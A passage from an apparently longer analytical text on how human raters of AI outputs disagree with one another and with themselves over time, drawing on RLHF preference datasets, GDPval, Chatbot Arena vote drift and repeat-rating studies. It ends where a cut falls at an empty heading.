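Most of the evidence on how people differ over AI outputs comes from preference datasets, in which raters compare answers to the same request. Developers collect these datasets mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where one model learns to predict which answers people prefer and a second model learns to write answers that the first one scores highly. Many teams report how often their raters agreed, so we can check how much verdicts vary between raters.

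### How a preference dataset is collected

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes its rating process in unusual detail. Labellers compared pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers first did many comparisons themselves, discussed disagreements with a few hired labellers, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. New labellers completed paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had preferred and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. For each pair, labellers wrote what the summaries seemed to mean before seeing the original post, then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better.

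The researchers gave most pairs to only one labeller so they could label as many pairs as possible. To measure agreement, they drew 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool. Labellers may disagree about many of the other pairs in such a dataset, but this can't be measured when each pair has only one label.

Other teams set the task up differently. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of several summaries. The researchers had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but found it hard to judge a labeller's work from them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked four to nine answers at once, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per request.

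In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic gave raters more discretion, largely leaving them to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one, or the more harmful one if they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic selected them for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement with anyone, whereas OpenAI's labellers agree partly because of how OpenAI chose them.

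Asking raters to compare two answers removes most of the level noise, because a harsh rater is harsh on both. The remaining noise is mainly pattern noise and occasion noise. Occasion noise may be a large share of it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer only 68% of the time.

### Agreement rates since 2020

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked people, mostly graduate students, to compare chatbots' answers to a set of open-ended questions called MT-Bench. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 people, including specialists in science and programming. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), people compared responses from AI agents that had to handle private information.

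The most demanding comparisons come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well models do the paid work of 44 occupations. Professionals from the relevant occupation received a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work. Three of them rated each piece of work by a model as better than, worse than or as good as a human expert's. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

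| Dataset | Task | Raters | Number of raters | Ties and exclusions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries (2020) | Choose the better of two summaries | Trained contractors | One for most pairs | Pairs without a preference excluded | 72% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Rank 4–9 answers | Screened contractors | About 40 in the team | Labellers skipped very unclear requests | 73% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (2022) | Choose between two replies in a chat | Crowdworkers, compared with researchers | One per chat | Weakest preferences excluded from the dataset | About 63% |
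| MT-Bench (2023) | Compare two chatbots' answers | Mostly graduate students | 58 in total | Ties excluded/included | 81%/63% |
| MultiPref (2024) | Compare two answers | Experts and crowdworkers | Four per pair | Ties allowed | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
| GDPval (2025) | Compare finished professional work | Experts in the occupation | Three per piece of work | Half credit if only one rater calls a tie | 71% |
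| HelpSteer3 (2025) | Compare two answers | General pool and specialists | Three to five per pair | No tie option; outlying labels and disputed pairs removed | Weighted kappa 0.89 |
| PrivacyAlign (2026) | Compare two agents' responses | Human annotators | 2.6 labels per pair on average | Covers only the labels kept | 78%, kappa 0.61 |

If raters choosing between two options agree 72% of the time, a second rater would reverse about 28 of every 100 verdicts. Coin tosses would reverse 50, so the raters' agreement is less than halfway from chance to complete agreement. If their errors are independent, each rater is right about 83% of the time, though that estimate is probably too high. Verdicts in ordinary preference data therefore vary a great deal with the rater.

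### Why the rates are not comparable

The agreement rates in the table are calculated by different rules, so they don't show that raters of chatbots in 2023 were more consistent than professionals in 2025. In the MT-Bench data, the rate falls from 81% to 63% when ties count. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues score a preference for the model's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's work as 0, and define the agreement between two raters as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Suppose two raters choose at random, each picking the model's work 40% of the time, the human's 40% and a tie 20%. Their average agreement would be 36% if only identical verdicts counted and 52% under the GDPval rule.

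Chance agreement also depends on the number of options. It is 25% when raters choose the best of four summaries and 50% when they choose between two, so an agreement rate of 60% is much further above chance with four options.

Agreement also depends on how alike the answers are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time when the least proficient labellers judged the hardest comparisons, and about 85% when the most proficient judged the easiest. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. In GDPval, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Agreement rates, like intraclass correlations, can therefore fall because the models have improved.

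Developers can also raise measured agreement by discarding votes that disagree. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three will always choose the same one, so keeping the three most similar votes would give perfect agreement among people who had not read the answers. Wang and colleagues used a rule of this kind for HelpSteer3, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). If five raters give −3, −2, +1, +2 and +2, the rule keeps the last three, and the pair enters the dataset as a clear preference for the second answer, although two of the five preferred the first. The rule inflates agreement less with six options than with two, but the kappa of 0.89 still describes only the votes that were kept, not how often two of the project's raters would agree.

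Removing disputed ratings can raise measured agreement, as an earlier dataset in the same series shows. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people rated the helpfulness of each answer on a five-step scale. Weighted kappa was 0.465 at first. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines, removed labels from annotators it did not trust, and kept only the three closest ratings for each answer. Removing about a tenth of the remaining samples, where ratings still differed widely, raised it to 0.791. By then the team had excluded about half of the annotations. The clearer guidelines may have improved the judgements, but these figures don't separate that effect from the effect of the deletions. When Zhang and colleagues restored the disputed pairs and compared which answer each rater preferred, weighted kappa was 0.389.

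*BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether models apply a user's stored preferences in the right contexts, keeps only cases on which all three annotators agreed. For example, it excludes cases where some annotators found a distinctive format readable and others thought it unsuitable for formal writing. This is reasonable for a test that needs an answer key, since a model should not lose points on a question that divides people. But because the cases were selected for agreement, the dataset can't be used to estimate how often people agree.

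The share of cases with any disagreement differs from the rate at which two raters disagree, and it grows with the number of raters. If each rater is independently right 83% of the time, two raters would agree on 72% of cases, but four would be unanimous on only 48%. Zhang and colleagues' finding of diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs, with four raters per pair, therefore does not mean that two raters disagree 39% of the time.

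### Do experts agree more?

Published rates give little evidence that professionals agree with one another more than crowdworkers do. The screened contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. The test selected people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful answers, which may not make them agree about ordinary ones. In the summarisation study, on a subset of pairs that the researchers had labelled most heavily, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the labellers 77%, a difference within the margins of error. The GDPval professionals, who knew their subject and spent over an hour on each comparison, agreed only 71% of the time.

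In HelpSteer3, weighted kappa was 0.894 for science and engineering, where raters needed a relevant degree, 0.897 for code, where they needed work experience, and 0.896 for the general pool. But Wang and colleagues had removed the outlying labels from all three groups, which would make their agreement look similar even if the specialists had originally agreed more.

Specialists usually receive harder work, so none of this proves that expertise makes no difference. A fair test gives specialists and ordinary crowdworkers the same pairs of outputs, as MultiPref does. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four judgements on each MultiPref pair came from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers.

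Expertise can also improve verdicts while reducing agreement. Suppose a fluent answer contains a false claim that no crowdworker notices, so they all prefer it to a correct but clumsy answer. The crowdworkers all agree and are all wrong. If 70% of experts notice the false claim and prefer the correct answer, each expert is right 70% of the time, but two experts agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An organisation that chose raters by their agreement rate would therefore pick the less accurate group.

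OpenAI also compared the professionals' 71% agreement rate with that of an automated grader, which agreed with individual professionals 66% of the time. The difference of about five percentage points probably understates the gap in accuracy, because the professionals' own mistakes lower both rates and bring them closer together. Ignoring ties and again assuming independent errors, the professionals would be right about 82% of the time and the grader about 74%.

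### What people disagree about

Whether these disagreements are mistakes matters for the argument about noise. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and developed a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more disagreements from each dataset. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a disagreement can have several causes.

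| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
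| Mistakes or broken text in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues base their conclusion about taste on these figures, in which mistakes in the answers played a part in at most a quarter of cases. The table supports the claim that raters often disagree about style, but it is weaker evidence that they rarely err.

Some causes of disagreement are easier to see than others. Anyone can see that one answer about the necklaces is far longer than the other, but finding a false claim requires checking the facts. If a rater preferred the short answer because the long one contained a subtle mistake, someone reading the pair later could easily attribute the disagreement to length. Classifying the causes also required judgement, and the three researchers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

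Zhang and colleagues left out pairs on which every rater was indifferent or had only a slight preference, where a passing mood or a moment's inattention is most likely to decide the verdict. The percentages therefore describe disagreements in which at least one person felt strongly. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters strongly preferred opposite answers. Indifference can't easily explain these disagreements, though a mistake that only one rater noticed could.

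Vague requests are probably not the main cause of disagreement in GDPval. The professionals rated 89% of the tasks as well specified and 8% as underspecified. Even if they had disagreed completely about every underspecified task, this would explain only 8 of the 29 percentage points by which they fell short of full agreement. But a clear request still leaves raters to decide how to weigh a well-designed slide against a wrong figure, and the professionals often considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness.

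Two studies of helpfulness and safety suggest that some disagreement comes from weighing one goal against another. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. With separate questions, raters don't have to decide how much risk to accept for more helpfulness. Someone still has to decide that before acting on the two judgments, but an organisation can do so once for all cases.

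Safety is sometimes easier to agree on than helpfulness. In *RMB* (2024), students agreed on 86% of comparisons for harmlessness and 70% for helpfulness. This may depend on the examples, since raters will readily agree about safety if most of the unsafe answers are obvious.

### Three test cases

A useful test for error is whether the rater would withdraw the verdict after learning what they had missed. Ratings can be noisy even when none of them is an error by this test.

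Raters sometimes disagree because one of them misses a factual mistake. In HelpSteer2, a user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, which is a number whose powers produce every member of the group. One answer recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and doesn't find generators. A rater who knows this will mark the answer down, while one who doesn't may reward its confidence. The second rater's verdict is an error, because the rater would have no reason to defend it once someone explained what the sieve does, and almost no use of the ratings would benefit from keeping it. Raters can also disagree about a flaw they have both noticed, such as how much a wrong date matters.

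Raters can make the same error and agree, so the share of disagreements caused by error doesn't show how many verdicts are wrong. Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work. If every rater makes this mistake, they will agree perfectly, and the data will be biased towards invented sources.

When a request is ambiguous, raters can disagree without either of them having misread anything. Another user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a type of database). One model replied in the first person that it was robust and scalable. The other printed the prompt that a database shows when it is waiting for a command and asked what to do next. A rater who thinks the user wanted a playful monologue will prefer the first reply, and one who thinks the user wanted a simulation will prefer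 the second.

But the user presumably had something in mind, and a rater who learned what it was might well change the verdict. By the test above, one of the raters has made a mistake about the user, though an unavoidable one. Telling raters to be more careful would not help, but the organisation could ask the user or write down which reading raters should assume. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that OpenAI's labellers, who had not written most of the requests, may have misjudged what users intended. Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, knew what they had meant because they were judging replies to their own messages. The researchers who later checked their choices did not, which may be one reason the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time.

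Raters sometimes aren't shown information they need. In PrivacyAlign, annotators marked whether a response had left out something it should have included, but they saw only the responses, not the long record of the agent's actions. Agreement on omissions was 75.8%, with a kappa of only 0.12. As PrivacyAlign notes, the kappa is low mostly because omissions are rare, but it must also be hard to notice an omission without seeing the record.

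The third case is a difference of taste or values. One user asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and raters disagreed about which imitation was better. Another user asked what concepts to put into a video game about overthrowing the United States government. One model refused and the other gave an enthusiastic answer. Two raters who know every relevant fact could discuss this request and still disagree about whether a model should help. Neither is mistaken unless the developer has set a standard, such as a policy on political violence.

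As with the necklaces, whether this disagreement is noise depends on what the ratings are used for. The disagreement can help a developer estimate how many users a refusal would annoy, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether the model may give this answer.

What raters have been told about a model can also influence their verdicts, and this influence is neither a mistake about the answer nor an expression of taste. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six language models after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its abilities. Before using the model, people who had read an overstated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed, although the quality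 of the work depended only on which model they used. Participants rated a whole model, so the effect on a comparison of two answers may be smaller. Most raters would presumably want to correct a verdict that depended on a brand name, which makes it an error by the test above.

Raters can sometimes tell which model produced an output even when its name is hidden. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but warn that professionals could still have guessed the source from style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

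### Disagreement as information

The argument that disagreement is information starts from cases of taste and values. People want different things from an AI system, so two raters can express opposite preferences and both accurately report what they want, just as two people can truthfully name different favourite foods. A developer that treats the minority's answers as faulty measurements of what the majority wants throws away accurate data and ends up with a system that serves only some of its users.

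*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 from Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Someone from Sabah may have good reason to prefer an answer that gives 1963. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to locally relevant questions, many of them about values. For each question, three participants marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. On 79% of the 107 questions, at least two answers had majority support, so keeping only the most popular answer would discard another that most participants accepted.

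That percentage is weak evidence that participants held coherent points of view. They accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The count could also reflect generosity or carelessness, so the evidence for coherent points of view has to come from the reasons participants wrote down. Chua and colleagues quote some that reflect local or cultural perspectives.

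*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that each comparison has a hidden true preference. Its method estimates the true preferences from the votes, estimates how often each annotator reports them correctly, and uses those rates to improve the first estimates, repeating until the results settle. This works well if annotators differ because some know more or pay more attention. But if seven of ten annotators like long answers and three like short ones, the method would tend to treat the preference for length as true and give the three a low reliability score, even if their choices were consistent. Huang and colleagues say the hidden preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer, but the score still counts a consistent minority taste as inaccuracy.

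Researchers can't tell how much disagreement reflects stable taste unless they ask the same people to judge the same pairs of outputs again. If each person labels each pair only once, the labels mix lasting taste with occasion noise, which is the variation in a person's judgments of the same pair from one occasion to the next.

There is a strong argument that disagreement is noise even when it is sincere and stable. Suppose 60% of a company's reviewers would approve a certain answer and 40% would reject it, and all of them have thought about it carefully and would say the same next month. Each reviewer's convictions explain their vote, but the company sends the answer to whichever reviewer is free, so the outcome depends on who that is. The answer has a 60% chance of approval, and a second randomly chosen reviewer would contradict the first 48% of the time. These numbers would be the same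 if each reviewer had drawn lots with a 60% chance of approval.

With only one verdict, we also can't tell whether 60% or 95% of other reviewers would have agreed. Much preference data consists of such single verdicts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* usually collected one label per comparison. *ResponseRank* had four labels for every MultiPref pair but kept one at random for training "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

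The reply fails when an organisation keeps all the verdicts and reports how they are distributed. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on every annotator's label and predicting a spread of opinion instead of a single score. A report that 60% approve and 40% object describes the whole group, so it does not depend on which reviewer is on duty. Estimating those percentages reliably requires enough reviewers. With ten, the percentage who approve will typically miss the true 60% by about 15 points, and with three, a majority will reject the answer 35% of the time.

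Someone must also use the distribution to decide whether to release the answer. Zhang and colleagues mention developers who want a model to refuse if any user thinks it should. Applied to a random panel from the same company, this rule would block the answer 78% of the time with three reviewers and over 99% of the time with ten. Reporting the distribution therefore doesn't remove the effect of chance if the decision rule still depends on which reviewers are drawn.

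The reply is also weaker when the verdicts are averaged over thousands of answers, because the reviewers' differences largely cancel out. However, the average doesn't show which answers they disagreed on.

It also does not apply when there is a good reason for a particular person to judge. Someone who prefers short answers and rates replies in their own chat is not a randomly chosen rater, as long as the rating affects only what that person receives. An organisation may also decide that some people's judgement should count for more. *Beyond Consensus* cites work by Patton and colleagues (2019) in which community members labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. A company could reasonably prefer the community's reading, and the difference between the two groups would then no longer be due to chance.

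Choosing raters by group still leaves much of the variation, because people within a group also differ. *Beyond Consensus* reports that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more strongly than geography or culture does, and that demographic traits do not consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar. Even if a single reviewer comes from the right country and age group, the judgement still depends largely on which person is picked.

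If a company sends each doubtful output to the next free reviewer and acts on that reviewer's judgment, none of these exceptions applies, and nearly all the variation between its reviewers is unwanted. Better fact-checking would reduce the part that comes from error. To reduce the part that comes from differences in values, the company would have to choose which values its reviewers should apply and defend that choice to people who disagree.

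## How the same rater's judgements change over time

A rater may approve an answer on Monday and reject it on Friday, although neither the answer nor the instructions have changed. This variation is called occasion noise. It is more clearly unwanted than disagreement between people, because two reviewers with different values may both have good reasons for their verdicts, but hardly anyone wants a verdict to depend on the day the rater gives it.

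### Repeat ratings

To measure occasion noise, researchers ask the same person to judge the same item twice. They hide the repeats among new items and leave enough time for the person to forget the first verdict. Raters who recognise an item may repeat their earlier verdict, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. If each person has a usual choice for every pair and makes it with the same probability each time, the earlier formula for agreement between two raters gives a probability of 80%. Two people with identical preferences who were this inconsistent would also agree on only 68% of pairs, so that level of agreement within a team doesn't by itself show that its raters have different preferences.

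In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested repeat judgements more cleanly than most studies do. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate the overall quality of seven research ideas from 0 to 10. Six ideas were AI-generated, and one came from a recent paper in the researcher's own field. In a second survey, typically 23 days later, the published idea appeared again among six AI-generated ones. The participants did not know that an idea would return.

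The intraclass correlation between the two ratings of the published idea was 0.59, close to the pathologists' 0.61, so about two-fifths of the variance in the scores was occasion noise. This noise had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Two ratings of the idea by the same scientist would therefore have to differ by about 4.4 points to show with 95% confidence that the scientist's opinion had changed. Each scientist repeated only one idea, so the figures describe the group and can't be used to identify its less consistent members.

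### Similar items and identical items

Most datasets contain few exact repeats, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for near-repeats in two of them. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Both datasets used 100-point scales. They used software to find pairs of similar requests that the same person had rated, and counted a conflict when the two scores differed by at least 15 points. The median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of these pairs, and the median PluriHarms annotator on 36.7%.

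One person wrote "Hello" to a chatbot three times, received the same friendly greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call such ratings non-attitudes, a term from opinion research for answers people give when they have no opinion.

But similar requests are a poor substitute for identical items in PRISM, because the annotators were rating the replies. The researchers traced 136 conflicting pairs in detail. The requests were identical in 135 of them, but the replies were identical in only 65, and only 44 of those 65 pairs had replies from the same model. Two different replies to the same request may deserve very different scores, so more than half of these conflicts may not be inconsistencies.

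The published counts are also inconsistent. The main results give 136 conflicts among 683 pairs (19.9%), while an appendix gives 24,138 among 43,933 pairs (54.9%) at the same similarity threshold. The median of 56.4% is much closer to the second figure. Neither count shows how often people contradicted themselves on identical replies, because the researchers examined only the identical replies that had received conflicting scores. The 44 strictest cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often.

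PluriHarms has no identical requests, and its figure comes from seven pairs of similar ones. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these pairs differed in harm, so a careful annotator should have scored the two requests in each of those pairs differently. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 conflicts came from annotators who agreed with the researchers about which request was worse and scored it more than 15 points higher.

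In the other three pairs, which are a fairer test, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. In one pair, the first request asked how to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the second asked how to raise the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown. One annotator rated them 100 and 0. However, the first request averaged 80 and the second 65, so annotators seem to have found the first one's wording more alarming. The 29% therefore includes both occasion noise and reactions to wording, and the reactions to wording would recur if the same people rated the same requests again.

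Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the more inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Here they used a different measure of inconsistency: how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of that person's scores. An annotator who carefully separates mild privacy requests from serious ones would look inconsistent on this measure. The result therefore shows that verdicts depend on which annotators are on the panel, but doesn't establish that unstable ratings caused the changes.

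Exact repeats cost little to collect. The same researchers suggest that teams repeat 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but too few to rank careful annotators. An annotator who truly agrees with themselves 70% of the time could easily score 60% or 80% on 20 repeats.

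### Four changes that look alike

Drift, a lasting change in a rater's standard, is harder to detect than occasion noise because other changes can shift scores in the same way. Suppose a company's reviewers passed 80% of a model's answers in January and 70% in June. The reviewers may have become stricter, or a lenient reviewer may have left. Users may have started asking harder questions, or the developer may have changed the model. Retraining the reviewers would help if they had become stricter, and perhaps if a lenient reviewer had left, but not in the other two cases.

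An example of the second case comes from an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1. In the preliminary working paper *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) analysed 2,611 of its interviews from March to August 2026. Reviewers watched recordings and scored them on a nine-part checklist that included response delays and audio quality. One reviewer scored part of every batch. A second joined on 21 May and scored about half of each batch from then on.

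Within the same batches, the second reviewer scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. By 10 August he was scoring 43% of the recordings, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or about 0.34 standard deviations. On the first reviewer's scale, the agent had improved by 0.48 standard deviations since 9 May, but the raw average rose by only 0.13. Over the whole period the raw trend was almost zero, so anyone who looked only at the averages would have concluded that months of engineering had achieved nothing. After adjusting for reviewers, the agent improved by 0.10 standard deviations a month.

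The second reviewer was harsher than his colleague on some measures and more lenient on others. He scored response delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than she did and conversation structure only 0.13 lower, but he reported critical failures in fewer recordings (2%, compared with her 5%). The two differed most on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and least on whether an event such as a frozen picture had occurred. Zhang and Esposito note that Myford and Wolfe (2009) and Leckie and Baird (2011) found similar patterns in older research on raters.

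The difference between the two reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches, which is more variation than chance would explain. Either at least one reviewer's standard changed, or the two reacted differently to the interviews in different batches. Research on examination markers gives reason to take the first possibility seriously. Zhang and Esposito cite Congdon and McQueen (2000) and Myford and Wolfe for the finding that a rater's own severity drifts.

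Comparing two reviewers' scores can't reveal drift if both reviewers' standards shift in the same way. The first reviewer's scores rose by 0.12 standard deviations a month. The agent may have improved, the reviewer may have become more lenient, or both.

Support tickets are a separate source of evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers' scores. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which suggests that the agent did improve. But the share of applicants who came through referrals also fell, from 79% for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August, and referred applicants may differ from others in how readily they complain. The firm could have tested its reviewers directly by having them score some of the March recordings again in August.

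### Unchanged models on Chatbot Arena

The largest study of drift, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The study kept only pairs in which both models were fixed, meaning that each was either a dated version published by its vendor or a model anyone could download. It then compared earlier and later votes on the same pair, so a change in the votes could not come from a change in which models people were judging.

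The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. Most pairs did not last that long. The typical vote went to a pair that was on the site for about two months, so the researchers had to estimate the long-run trend by combining many overlapping pairs. Among the few pairs that people judged for at least six months, the share rose by 1.10 points a month.

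Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation on votes where one of the other explanations should have mattered less. If that explanation accounted for the whole rise, the rise should have disappeared.

| Explanation under test | Votes compared | Monthly rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | All votes on the same pair of models | 1.71 |
| Different voters | Same voter identifier | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Same identifier and same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |
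| Different requests | Adjusted for language, topic, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
| Different requests | Easy English requests with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Hidden changes to the models | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Hidden changes to the models | Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Votes between one edit of the page and the next | 1.03 |

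The rise persists in every row, though it shrinks in several. The researchers conclude that the voters became harder to satisfy. That probably explains part of the rise, but two weaknesses in the data make it difficult to say how much.

The first concerns the voter identifier, which comes from the voter's network address. People in one household, office or university can share an address, so the "same voter" in May and August may be two people. One person can also have several addresses. The study found that people casting their first recorded vote were harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points per month, and attributed this to newcomers having higher standards. Some of these newcomers may have been regular voters on a new connection.

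The other weakness is that voters wrote their own requests, so even when one person met the same two models twice, they usually read different answers. The records contain no text, only labels for features such as topic and difficulty, and these explain about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair of models. If voters learned to ask questions that every model answers badly, "both are bad" votes would rise without any change in standards, and the labels might not reflect the change in questions. Chen and colleagues calculate that, under standard assumptions, unrecorded features would have to matter 36 times as much as recorded ones to explain the whole trend. Changes in requests are therefore unlikely to explain all of it, but they could explain part.

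They also tested whether people vote more harshly just after seeing a strong model. The website chose the models, so voters could not influence which ones they had just seen. Voters who had seen stronger models in the previous round were no harsher in the next. If standards rose, they seem to have risen gradually rather than in reaction to the last good answer.

Over the same period, the models on the site improved greatly. A typical model from August 2024 has an expected score of about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in the first month and 20.6% in the last, so a developer who tracked only this share would have seen no progress.

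### Frozen reference pairs

If standards drift equally for all models, evaluators can measure the drift on some models and subtract it from the results of others. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's comparisons in January and 23% in June. Over the same months, the rejection rate for other pairs of unchanged models, which serve as frozen references, rises by 7 percentage points. Subtracting this from the model's 8-point rise leaves 1 point, so its results have hardly changed relative to the others.

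Chen and colleagues tested this on eighteen fixed models. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift only from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the votes on its pairs. Before the correction, seventeen of the eighteen seemed to be getting significantly worse, and rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, and three models still had a significant rise while one had a significant fall.

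The correction works whatever the shared cause is. If everybody's questions became harder, rejections would also rise on the reference pairs, and the subtraction would remove that rise. The correction therefore makes scores from different months easier to compare, but its success isn't evidence that the voters changed. The anchor items described earlier, which are saved answers to saved questions, would be a stricter reference, because a change in verdicts on them can't come from the model or the question. Raters could score a few of them every month.

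A reference can also add noise, as the study of research ideas shows. After the first survey, Zhang, Wang and Chen tuned an AI system to the scientists' ratings and used it to select the AI-generated ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the unchanged published idea also gained 0.44 points. After subtracting each scientist's change on the published idea, the apparent gain became a loss of 0.16 points, and the researchers concluded that the gains from tuning were temporary.

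The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The gain of 0.44 was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the scientists' average standard may not have changed. This makes the corrected change uncertain too. Its interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so it could be an improvement larger than the original 0.29. Having each scientist rate one idea twice is enough to show that individual ratings are noisy, but not enough to correct a small change in the average. If each scientist had rated ten unchanged ideas twice, and the errors had been independent, the uncertainty about the drift would have been about a third as large.

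The scientists' ratings became more generous, if they changed at all, while the Arena votes became harsher. Chen and colleagues also cite research on an online labour market where feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. An organisation therefore has to measure the drift in its own ratings, because it can't assume the direction and apply a standard correction.

### Judging one answer and comparing two

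On Chatbot Arena, a vote for one answer over the other is a comparison, but a vote for "both are bad" is an absolute judgement, because the voter judges both answers against some idea of what is good enough. In Chen and colleagues' simple model, a voter rejects both answers if the better one falls below a threshold. Suppose a voter would give two answers 5 and 7 out of 10 and accepts anything from 6 up. The voter picks the second answer. If the threshold rises to 8, the voter rejects both, but still thinks the second is better.

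The 2024 votes fit this account. Among votes that chose a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend between January and August (95% interval for the total change: −1.9 to 1.9 points). Over the same period, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. Almost all the additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the answers, and the share of ties hardly changed.

Comparisons were less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share of the winning votes fell to 9.4 points below its May level within the first months, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. There were few votes then, on a small set of early models, so this may be weak evidence about comparisons in general. But the flat trend covers only the later part of the data, and it is a combined figure, so opposite changes in individual pairs could cancel out.

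Comparisons still leave occasion noise, and in human fallback they often aren't available. A reviewer given a single doubtful answer must decide whether it is good enough to send, which is an absolute judgement of the kind that drifted on Chatbot Arena. The company could instead ask the reviewer whether the answer is better than a saved, barely acceptable one. This would tie the decision to a fixed example, although reviewers would still have to agree on how to compare answers to different questions.

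### When a changed standard is an improvement

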